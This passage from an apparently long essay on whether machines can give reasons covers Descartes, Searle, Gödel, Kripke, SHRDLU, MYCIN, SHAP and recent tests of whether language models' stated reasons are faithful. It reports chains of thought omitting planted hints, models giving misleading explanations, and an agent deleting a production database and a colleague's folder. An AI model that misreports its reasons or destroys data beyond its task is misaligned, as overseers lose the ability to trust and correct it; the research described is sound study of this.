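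The argument's weak premise is that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action, which was reasonable to think given the clockwork of the 1630s. Turing thought that many claims about what machines could never do were generalisations from the machines people had seen, each of which served one narrow purpose. A digital computer can do a new job when someone gives it a new program. A trained network can do many jobs without a new program, because the same numbers produce its answers about tax, sonnets and disk space.

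In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would fit Descartes's picture. It looks up every remark in a gigantic table of possible conversations. Millière and Buckner explain that language models are not like this because, although the models memorise some passages word for word, their capacity for memorising is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data.

Models now converse fluently on almost any subject, and Millière and Buckner report that they reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They still fail in odd ways, and rewording a problem can make their performance collapse. Sceptics conclude that models succeed only on problems similar to their training examples. Experiments with artificial languages help test this claim, because the experimenter controls what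 the network is trained on. Standard networks could put familiar words into familiar structures almost perfectly, but failed almost completely at sentences with deeper nesting than any in their training. Later researchers traced much of the failure to superficial features of the test material, and removing those features improved results considerably. Descartes asked only for what the dullest person can do, and current models meet that standard in ordinary conversation.

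However, a reply can be appropriate without being true of the speaker. In 2022 Google's chatbot LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it meditated. When he asked what that meant for an AI, it answered, "I sit quietly for a while every day". Morioka points out that LaMDA had no body to sit with, and suspects that the answer came from something a human author had written about meditation. The reply fits the meaning of the question, so Descartes would have had to count it as a pass. Similarly, the reason a machine gives for an action can be what a person would say without being true of the machine.

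Machines do much worse on the test of action. Agents can finish long programming jobs, but no machine yet acts sensibly across tasks as different as comforting a child and mending a tap. Morioka connects Descartes's point with the frame problem, which researchers began to discuss in the 1960s. The problem is how a system can tell which facts matter to what it is about to do without checking them all. If the agent's own account is right, something like this problem led to the loss of PocketOS's database, because the agent never checked whether its command would affect anything beyond the test copy.

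Descartes's argument would also rule out reasoning by brains, since a brain is a finite arrangement of parts. He accepted this and placed reason in an immaterial soul. But if language models pass his language test, then a finite arrangement of parts can do at least that much, and the models' failures in action look like current faults or limits of a particular design. The ability he had in mind matters to reason-giving, because someone who defends an action must be able to answer objections they did not foresee. Neither of his tests shows whether the stated reason was the one acted on.

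### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. He matches the shapes against the rules and passes out other shapes. The rules are so good that people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. When someone outside asks in Chinese whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle follows the rules and passes out the Chinese for "No, he didn't."

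Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because programs work on symbols by their shape alone, while minds have thoughts that are about things. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he has everything a computer could get from the program, but he still understands no Chinese.

Suppose the next slip contains the question of why the room thinks the man did not eat the hamburger, and Searle passes out symbols that mean it was burnt. He does so because he is following the rules in the book, not because of anything about a hamburger. If only Searle could have a reason here, then nobody has the reason given in the answer.

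The systems reply is that the man in the room acts only as a processor, and any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and slips. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the entire system and still not understand. But defenders of the reply can say that his body would then be running two systems, one that speaks English and one that answers in Chinese, with different information available to each. The Chinese-answering system can use the fact that the hamburger was burnt, whereas the English speaker has never heard of the hamburger. The English speaker's lack of understanding therefore doesn't show that the other system lacks it too.

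The robot reply is to connect the Chinese room to the world by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle answers that he still wouldn't know that some of the slips he received came from the camera, or that some of those he handed out drove the motors. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has given up the claim he was attacking, that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. That is fair, but it makes his argument less useful against machines in general, because an engineer can supply the connections.

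#### Whether a model's words refer

A later version of the robot reply appears in the dispute over whether a language model's words refer to anything. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a dictionary written in Chinese would find each symbol defined by other symbols and never learn what any of them refers to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text is in this position and so cannot learn meaning.

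Millière and Buckner set out the replies. On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers because a chain of use connects it to the thing first given that name. People refer to Aristotle even if most of what they believe about him is wrong. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models' words could refer too, because models learn from text written by people whose words belong to such chains. Kripke also thought that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers argue that a model's design, which makes it continue existing usage, takes the place of that intention, while others drop the requirement. Models also invent names with no earlier chain of use, for example for parts of pictures they have made out of typed characters.

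Another reply holds that a word's meaning depends on its place in a network of related concepts. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object that a camera could record, but text is a good guide to what follows from calling something just. Critics doubt that statistical connections between words amount to inferential ones, which can be correct or incorrect.

The disk agent's words are connected more directly to things. It got the folder's path from a listing of the actual disk, and the command it wrote with that path deleted the folder. If reference requires contact with the thing, the agent had that contact both when it read the listing and when it ran the command. But it may still not have meant anything by the path in the way a person would. Emma Borg, for example, accepts that models' outputs have inherited meaning but denies that models have the "original intentionality" she thinks agency requires.

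#### Feeling and the sonnet

Turing had already answered an objection close to Searle's. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, since we never feel other people's feelings. He preferred to test understanding by asking questions, as examiners do to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. He imagined an examiner questioning a sonnet's writer about the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the writer says it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the writer says nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

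Turing's examiner asks for reasons, and the author gives good ones. They support the choice of words, and when the examiner overcomes one, the author can produce another. But they do not establish that scansion settled the choice when the author wrote the line, so Turing's oral examination tests for understanding better than it tests for operative reasons. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought that nobody had to solve the mystery before answering his question about machines.

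Searle held that brains are machines that understand because of their biology, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could understand too. By his own account, then, his argument does not rule out every machine. But the Chinese room is persuasive because we look inside and find only symbols being moved around by rule, and looking inside a brain would not reveal understanding either. Leibniz made this point in the *Monadology* by imagining a perceiving machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor would find parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Searle needs to say which powers of nerve cells make the difference, and he never did so in any detail.

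Whether Searle's argument rules out machines giving reasons depends on what "understand" means. The argument is most persuasive if the word means the conscious experience of grasping a sentence, which is what Searle notices he lacks. But a machine could lack this experience and still act on the information that a folder is unused, and accurately report doing so. The argument is less persuasive if "understand" means having states that are about folders, though this meaning matters more for reason-giving because a machine without such states could give no reasons at all.

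### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem in logic, Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, shows minds to be different from machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. The theorem concerns formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, and a person or a computer could apply these rules mechanically.

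1. Take any machine that proves statements of arithmetic. Some formal system F proves exactly what the machine can prove.
2. If F is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, Gödel's method gives a sentence G which amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved it, F would contradict itself. So a consistent F does not prove G, and G is true.
3. A mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true.
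4. She can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and since the machine could be any machine, she is not a machine.

The problem is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional as well as she can. To assert G, she has to know that F is consistent. She may well know this for a small, familiar system. But if F is meant to capture everything she could prove, she has to know that her own mathematical reasoning is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

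Careful people have been wrong about whether their own principles are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be evident truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people reject some statements and give up contradictions when they notice them. But engineers could build a machine that does the same, and people may still hold contradictions they haven't noticed.

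As Buechner recounts the exchange, David Lewis argued in 1969 that Lucas could prove a machine's Gödel sentence only if he could also prove the theorems of what Lewis called Lucas arithmetic. Some of those proofs may have infinitely many premises, and Lewis doubted that a finite human being could manage them. Lucas replied in 1970 that Lewis had missed that the argument is a contest, in which the other side names a machine and Lucas finds the sentence that defeats it. Lewis was still unconvinced in 1979.

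Turing discussed Gödel's result eleven years before Lucas's paper. He accepted that every machine has questions it cannot answer, but he saw no proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. He wrote that people often answer questions wrongly themselves, so they should not be too pleased at finding a machine fallible. He added that finding a question one machine cannot answer does not show superiority over all machines, because another machine might answer it.

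A person can face something similar. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley presented Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. We do not take this as evidence that Lucas could not reason.

If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the argument would rule out brains as well. Penrose avoided this by proposing that brains use a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in quantum effects inside nerve cells. A machine built to use the same process would then escape the argument too. In any case, the argument would deny machines only a part of mathematical insight. An agent doesn't need to prove its own Gödel sentence to tell a colleague why it deleted her folder. Language models also contradict themselves, as people do,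 so their output is nothing like a consistent list of theorems.

### Whether a physical process can add

Aristotle argues in *De Anima* III.4 that the intellect, unlike sight, has no bodily organ. He says that the intellect can think of anything, so it must not be mixed with anything, and an organ would give it a physical character of its own. He adds that a very loud sound leaves us unable to hear a soft one, but thinking about something highly intelligible does not make us worse at thinking about simpler things.

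Strokes and drugs can damage reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with an intellect that has no organ. An organ with definite physical properties can also carry information about things that lack them, just as the same letters on paper can describe a whale or a theorem. But in a modern version of the argument, a brain is not enough for thought, even if thought needs one.

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, bases this version on an example of Kripke's. Define an operation called quaddition, written ⊕:

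x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All her answers so far fit addition, but they also fit quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. She is now asked for 68 + 57. She should answer 125 if she has been adding all along, but 5 if she has been quadding. Kripke imagines a sceptic who asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer. Her past answers do not settle it, and neither does her having said "I mean plus", since the sceptic can ask what she meant by "plus".

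For an ordinary calculator, 57 is too small a number to cause trouble, because anyone can type in 68 + 57 and see. Ross therefore moves the point at which the two operations differ to somewhere the machine will never reach, such as sums too long for it or a date after it has broken down. Everything the machine ever does then fits addition and also fits some rival. His argument is short:

1. Some thinking is determinate. When I add, I am doing something that would give the sum in every case, and I am not doing something else that gives different answers.
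2. No physical process is determinate in this way, because it always fits rival functions equally well.
3. So that thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross concludes that no calculator or computer adds. He says that such a machine "adds the way puppets walk", producing the result without performing the activity. He also claims, with less confidence, that all thought, including asserting and intending, has a determinate form.

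#### Can the machine's workings settle it?

One objection to the second premise appeals to the machine's internal circuits. Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, argues that there is a definite difference between an AND gate, which gives a signal only when both its inputs do, and an OR gate, which needs only one. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, replies, following Kripke, that a circuit that behaves like an OR gate might be a faulty AND gate, and that whether something counts as a fault depends on what the circuit is supposed to do.

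The simplest example is a wire. *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz, 2026) takes it from the computer scientist Edward Stabler. If three pulses of voltage go in, three come out, so the wire seems to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. But suppose the wire passes at most ten pulses and gives no output for a longer sequence. Its behavior then fits the identity function with a breakdown above ten, but it fits "quidentity" equally well, a function that returns the number up to ten and zero above that. Stabler says that the wire computes identity because it would go on returning the number if it kept working normally. Ramos-Díaz answers that "normally" assumes the conclusion, because a quidentity device is working normally when it gives no output for eleven pulses.

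This seems right but incomplete. Physics describes what the wire does, but calling any of it an error requires a standard from outside physics. For artefacts, that standard usually comes from the designer. As Burgess points out, a brain has no designer to consult, so Kripke's argument leaves less basis for attributing errors to a brain, considered purely as a physical object, than to a calculator.

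Training might supply a standard of correctness for networks, as natural selection might for brains. Millière and Buckner describe theories on which a state is mistaken when it fails to do what a history of selection or learning shaped it to do. On these theories, a model can be wrong about whether a subject is plural. But they don't solve the quaddition problem, because any training set is finite and some rival function fits every example in it. Burgess also denies that natural selection gives anything a purpose. On this view, the heart pumps blood, but without a designer it is not *for* pumping blood.

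#### The cost of saying that nobody adds

A philosopher could reject the first premise and say that people, like machines, only approximate addition. Ross thinks this would have enormous consequences, because no argument would ever be strictly valid, including the one against him. He also argues that to deny that we add, one has to know what addition is, which already takes a determinate thought.

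A better reply accepts that people add but questions Ross's account of what adding requires. He thinks something in a single act of thought must rule out every rival to addition in all possible cases. It is hard to see how anything could do this, and making the thought immaterial does not obviously help. Kripke's sceptic was asking about a mind, and rejected evidence from introspection as well as from behaviour. Feser answers that this works against sensations and mental images, which Ross never claimed were determinate or immaterial, but not against intellectual thought. Kripke, however, also considered the suggestion that meaning addition is a unique kind of mental state, and called it desperate because it leaves wholly mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many sums. If Ross says that an immaterial thought simply does settle them, he has not explained how.

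If adding requires less than this, people can add without being immaterial, and the argument no longer distinguishes people from machines. Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, without endorsing it, a solution that appeals to the practice of a community. This raises the question of whether a machine could belong to such a community.

Burgess remarks in passing that you can ask him whether he is multiplying but cannot ask a machine. That was true of calculators in 2016. A language model will now answer that it is multiplying, and explain how multiplication differs from a function that gives the same results up to some very large number. This does not refute Kripke, who would ask what makes the model's word "multiplying" mean multiplication, though he asked the same question about people's words.

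Ross accepts that his argument applies to brains too, and concludes that people, since they reason, are not merely physical. A critic who is sure that people are merely physical can conclude instead that one of his premises is false. Even someone who accepts the argument needs a further premise to show that no machine could ever reason. Turing considered the theological objection that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God has given to human beings and not to machines. He replied that an omnipotent God could give a soul to anything suitable, and that in building thinking machines we would be providing homes for the souls God creates, as we do in having children. Ross does not make that theological claim, but he too would have to explain why an immaterial intellect could go with a human body but never with an artificial one.

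If the argument works, it rules out giving reasons, not just consciousness. Feser stresses that it concerns the ability to form concepts, make judgements and reason from one judgement to another. Someone who concludes that a folder may be deleted, because unused folders may be deleted and this one is unused, is reasoning in one of the forms that Ross says no physical process can have. If his claim about all thought is also right, a machine could not even assert that the folder was unused.

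Yet he requires far more determinacy than anyone needs to find out why the agent acted. Any consideration has rivals that fit all the evidence, such as being unused until the year 3000 and large thereafter, but the colleague does not need to exclude those. She wants to know whether the agent chose her folder because it was unused or because it was large, and experiments that vary one of these at a time can help show which.

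## Programs built to explain their own decisions

In the 1970s, some programmers wrote programs that worked through human-written goals and rules and stored the steps. When someone asked why a program had acted, it looked up those steps. Without such a record, experimenters have to vary one consideration at a time to find out why a machine acted.

### SHRDLU's goals

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program moved a simulated robot arm around a table of blocks and pyramids, and people typed commands and questions to it in English. To carry out a command, SHRDLU set a goal, then set the smaller goals needed to reach it, and kept unfinished goals in a list called a stack.

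Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, prints a conversation in which the user tells the program to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. One of the red blocks was a cube with a green pyramid on top of it. When the arm picked up the pyramid, the program was working on roughly these goals, each serving the one above it:

1. Stack up the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube.
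2. Put the red cube on a large green cube.
3. Clear off the red cube.
4. Get rid of the green pyramid.
5. Pick up the green pyramid.

Later the user asked why SHRDLU had picked up the pyramid. The program found the goal behind that action, goal 4, and put it into English: "to get rid of it". The user asked why again, and the program moved up to goal 3 and answered that it was cleaning off the red cube. It answered the next two questions with goals 2 and 1. When the user asked why it had stacked the blocks, no higher goal was left, and it answered, "because you asked me to". To answer "how" questions, it moved down the goal structure and listed the smaller goals.

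These answers meet Davidson's demand, since the goal of clearing the cube led the program to move the pyramid. The procedure for clearing an object first checks whether anything is on top of it, so if nothing had been on the cube, SHRDLU would not have moved the pyramid.

The record also kept SHRDLU from explaining events that had not happened. When the user asked why it had dropped the biggest block, the program found no such event in its memory and replied that it could not explain a non-existent event.

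But the stack held only goals. When several objects would serve a goal, the programming language tried one and moved on to another only if the first led to failure, so the stack held no reason for choosing the first. SHRDLU also could not inspect its own procedures. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered that it did not know, because there was no example on the table. A person who says "because you asked me to" can usually explain why they do what others ask, but SHRDLU could give no further reason.

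### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. It had hundreds of if-then rules from medical experts, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity, then checked whether their conditions were met by using more rules or asking the doctor. It stored this search as a tree of goals and recorded which rules had succeeded and why others had failed.

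*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes an exchange in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital and the doctor asked why it needed the information.

1. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN answered that the information would help determine the organism's category, and displayed rule 037. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the rule gave evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to a family called the Enterobacteriaceae.
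2. The doctor typed WHY again. MYCIN moved up one goal and answered that it needed the category to identify the organism. It displayed rule 003, which connects the two.
3. The doctor typed HOW, with the number of the statement about oxygen. MYCIN moved down the tree and cited rule 027, which had supported that statement with a strength of 0.8.
4. The doctor typed HOW for the staining result. No rule had produced it, so MYCIN answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

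In MYCIN, the WHY command explained the purpose of a question the program had asked, and the HOW command gave the evidence for a conclusion. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion by reporting what had prevented it from using the relevant rules.

Explanations like these are faithful by construction, because the program reads them from the goals and rules that produced its behaviour. A programmer could instead write an explanation in advance for each part of a program and have the computer display it on request. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, points out that someone can then change the program without changing the text, so that the text no longer describes what the program does. MYCIN ran a small risk of this kind. Its explanation routines read the rules, but not the code that decided when to try each rule. Programmers had built that knowledge into the routines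 by hand, so some explanations would have become false if someone had changed the code without updating the routines.

### Where the answers ran out

William Clancey found the limits of these explanations when he used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not explain why it was sound. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey gives the missing steps: the drug binds to growing bone, this discolours the teeth, and people do not want discoloured teeth. The experts had omitted these steps because the steps are the same for every patient, so the program could reach the right decision without them.

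A doctor who knows that the rule exists to prevent stained teeth can break it when a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work. MYCIN had no way to detect that such a case was an exception. It had general rules, as Aristotle's healer with the art does, but it lacked the healer's knowledge of why they hold.

The program also could not explain the order of its questions. Sometimes the order of conditions within a rule reflected a strategy that the rule's author had never written down. In other cases the order had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

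Clancey reports that physicians, too, very often cannot explain why the rules they follow are correct, or can explain them only slowly and tentatively. People can also be satisfied by a false explanation. Medical students learned that a low level of glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited this story, though it remains a good way to remember the rule.

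William Swartout compared programs like MYCIN to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. He was working on a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too large. When a doctor asked why the program had asked for the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was trying to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate, but it didn't explain what calcium had to do with digitalis, which a doctor would want to know.

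Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the advisory program and kept a record of how it did so. He gave it two kinds of knowledge:

- Facts about the heart. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart take over its pacemaking, which may lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation.
- Principles about what to do. If some finding makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

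XPLAIN started with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. It then applied the principle to the facts, found two matches, calcium and potassium, and wrote code to check each one. If a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, it could explain that low potassium and digitalis both raise the risk of fibrillation, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

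XPLAIN used the facts about fibrillation to decide which checks to write into the program, but the running program never used them when it reduced a dose. Citing those facts in the explanation was still not a rationalization. A driver who always checks the mirror out of habit can truthfully say that she does it to avoid hitting cyclists, if that is why she formed the habit. But Swartout had supplied both the principle and the concern behind it, and XPLAIN could not justify the principle or say why a patient's death is bad.

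Clancey also supplied some of the knowledge MYCIN lacked. He wrote a program that explained its 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to the way an infection develops. MYCIN's inability to justify its rules was therefore a limit of one design, and engineers could remove that limit by recording more of what the experts knew.

### Estimating influence from outside

Developers who train a model on past loans don't write rules about whom to refuse. They can inspect every number in the model, but none translates into a sentence like rule 037. Many explanation methods therefore bypass the model's inner workings and run it on altered inputs to estimate how much each part of the real input contributed to the output.

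Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants out of 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 55. One applicant, who has a low income and recently missed a payment, scores 20. To explain her score, we compare her with a typical applicant and run the model on every combination of their characteristics.

| Income | Missed payment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 70 |
| Low | No | 60 |
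| Typical | Yes | 50 |
| Low | Yes | 20 |

The applicant scores 50 points less than the typical one. Low income costs 10 points by itself but 30 when there is also a missed payment, so how much of the 50 should we blame on income? A common answer comes from the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payment fairly among players who earned it together. It averages what each feature contributes over the possible orders of adding them:

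Income: ½ [(60 − 70) + (20 − 50)] = −20

Missed payment: ½ [(50 − 70) + (20 − 60)] = −30

These add up to the full 50 points. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used method called SHAP on this idea. An older method, LIME, fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour near a single case. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that if the simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the scores for each feature.

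People can easily misread these numbers, because a Shapley value is an average over combinations of features, not the change that would follow from removing one feature. The table shows that without the missed payment, the applicant would have scored 60 and got the loan. But if she added the 30 points back to her score of 20, she would get 50 and wrongly conclude that the bank would have refused her anyway.

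The result also depends on whom we compare her with. If we compare her with someone who has a typical income but has also missed a payment, the missed payment gets a score of zero and her income accounts for the whole difference, which is now 30 points. The model and the refusal have not changed. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) discusses several such choices, which give different results for the same prediction.

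With two features we needed four scores, but with twenty we would need more than a million, so in practice SHAP usually estimates the values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's general-purpose version does this by assuming that features are independent and the model is linear. Among real applicants, though, income and missed payments are probably related. MYCIN could look up the rule it had used, so its explanations needed no such assumptions.

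### Causes or reasons?

Even if the figure of −30 is accurate, it doesn't explain why a missed payment should count against the applicant, so it gives her and a loan officer no reasoning to debate. The officer could explain that people who have just missed one payment often miss another. The applicant could reply that she missed hers because she was in hospital, and the officer might then give it less weight.

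Graff holds that someone who offers a reason explanation must be able to answer such questions correctly on the decision-maker's behalf. He concludes that explanations of opaque models are better understood as causal. They show what affected the output. Calling them reasons may lead people to expect more from them and rely too heavily on the model.

One view he opposes is that of Kevin Baum and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that AI systems should give reasons to the people who make the final decision. In their main example, a manager called Herbert puts an applicant, April, among his top three, but the hiring system that advises him leaves her out. Herbert knows the system is generally reliable but could be biased against Black women like April. Its advice may also reflect something he missed, for instance that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without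 an explanation he can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the advice or ignores it.

Baum and colleagues add that he may not be responsible for what he does. If he follows biased advice and cannot know that it is biased, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. As with Anscombe's question "Why?", it matters under which description he knows his action. They propose telling him which considerations influenced the system's advice, how strongly, and in what role.

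The role matters because considerations can do more than count for or against something. Suppose that April went to Yale, but only because her mother bribed the university. The bribe might count against hiring her, or it might only cancel the credit she would otherwise get for Yale. If the system reports only that it would have recommended her without the bribe, Herbert cannot tell which role the bribe played. He could not tell from a single attribution score for the bribe either.

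Much of the dispute with Graff is about what counts as a reason. Baum and colleagues deliberately use a thin definition, under which a system's reason is information that plays a certain part in producing its recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of it. By this definition, the script that deletes every file older than ninety days might also have reasons. Graff is right that this is less than we mean when we ask a person for her reasons. But Herbert may not need more. He can judge whether a short stay in the job matters, and if he rejects April because of it, the reason is his and he can defend it.

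Herbert does need the explanation to be faithful, and here the proposal is weaker. Baum and colleagues want explanations to cite information that contributed to the recommendation, but they accept that many systems are too complex to read. They suggest building a simpler system that gives similar recommendations for similar applicants, and attributing reasons to that system instead. But two systems can make the same recommendations for different reasons. If nearly all the applicants from one college live in one neighbourhood, a simple model that relies on the college will match a complex one that relies on the postcode. Herbert would then read that April's college counted against her, when the original system had marked her down for where she lives.

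## Whether a language model's stated reason is the one it acted on

If a language model had advised Herbert, he would not need a simpler stand-in for it. He could ask why it left April out, and it would answer in a sentence he could evaluate. But he would have no record like MYCIN's to check the answer against.

Researchers therefore test a model's explanation as one could test the disk agent's, by changing the case. If the model cites April's qualifications, Herbert can change only those, resubmit the application and see whether the advice changes. He can do the same with something the explanation did not mention, such as her postcode. Each factor he changes falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the explanation mentioned it and whether changing it changed the advice.

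| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the decision | Disclosed influence | Hidden influence |
| Changing it changes nothing | False credit | Rightly left out |

Hidden influence and false credit both make an explanation unfaithful, but a test may check for only one of them. False credit is also harder to establish than the table suggests, because a factor can contribute to a decision that another factor would have produced alone, as with the folder that was both large and unused.

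In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran a different kind of test, in which they kept the case the same and corrupted the chain of thought to see whether the answer changed. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use the term "causal faithfulness" for what this tests, which is whether the decision depends on the written reasoning. They distinguish it from "explanatory faithfulness", the kind Herbert needs, which is whether the explanation reflects how the model decided.

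### Planted hints

The best-known early tests looked for influences that a model's explanation left out. An experimenter adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation would mention it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, did not always disclose the hints either.

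Such experiments showed that a fluent explanation can omit the factor that decided a model's answer. They are less useful for testing newer models, because if a hint no longer changes a model's answer, an explanation that omits the hint can still be faithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. A model that ignores every planted hint may still misreport its reasons for other decisions, such as turning down a loan.

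### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues start from what a faithful explanation should let a reader do. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, someone who believes it should be better at guessing what the model will say about a similar but younger patient. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model receives a case, such as a patient's profile, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
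2. The researchers pick a second case from the same data that differs from the first in at most two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the second case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The measure is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

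NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% of the time with it. Accuracy rises by 10 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third. This is a net figure, so in 100 guesses the explanation might have corrected 15 wrong ones and spoiled 5 right ones. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction with the explanation, zero means that accuracy did not change, and a negative value means that it fell.

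The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and used five predictors. On average, every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives NSG values between 11% and 37%. The result also held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

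Some explanations were much worse than the average suggests. In one dilemma, a car that continued straight would kill four men, and a car that swerved would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The stated rule requires the car to go straight both times. A preference for sparing women fits both choices, since the four men die in each version. Each model answered each case only once, so chance could have produced the reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

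Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong guess. About 7% of cases met this definition for the leading models, and up to 15% for the smallest. The researchers conclude that models mainly had trouble putting into words how they used the relevant facts. There was little evidence that models were hiding prejudice. When they guessed people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of errors, compared with 43% for diabetes, so stated reasons may be weakest for the kind of decision people most want justified.

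#### What a borrowed explanation can do

An explanation might improve prediction just by setting out why anybody would give that answer, without reporting anything particular to the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the predictors' errors, and the replacements removed 31.7%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

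So an outsider could supply about 90% of the benefit. The rest is small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Introspection experiments test that claim more directly.

Explanations also influence models' own answers, which is another reason for caution. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several models the same chain of thought with explicit statements of the answer removed. On medical calculations, agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. A model that uses an explanation to predict another model's answer may likewise adopt the explanation's conclusion, and predict well only because the other model reaches the same conclusion.

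An explanation can also lead to correct predictions when it gives the wrong reason, as when it cites April's college but the model relied on her postcode. Only applicants whose college and postcode would lead to different decisions would reveal the mistake, and real data may contain few of them.

### Acting on the explanation's own terms

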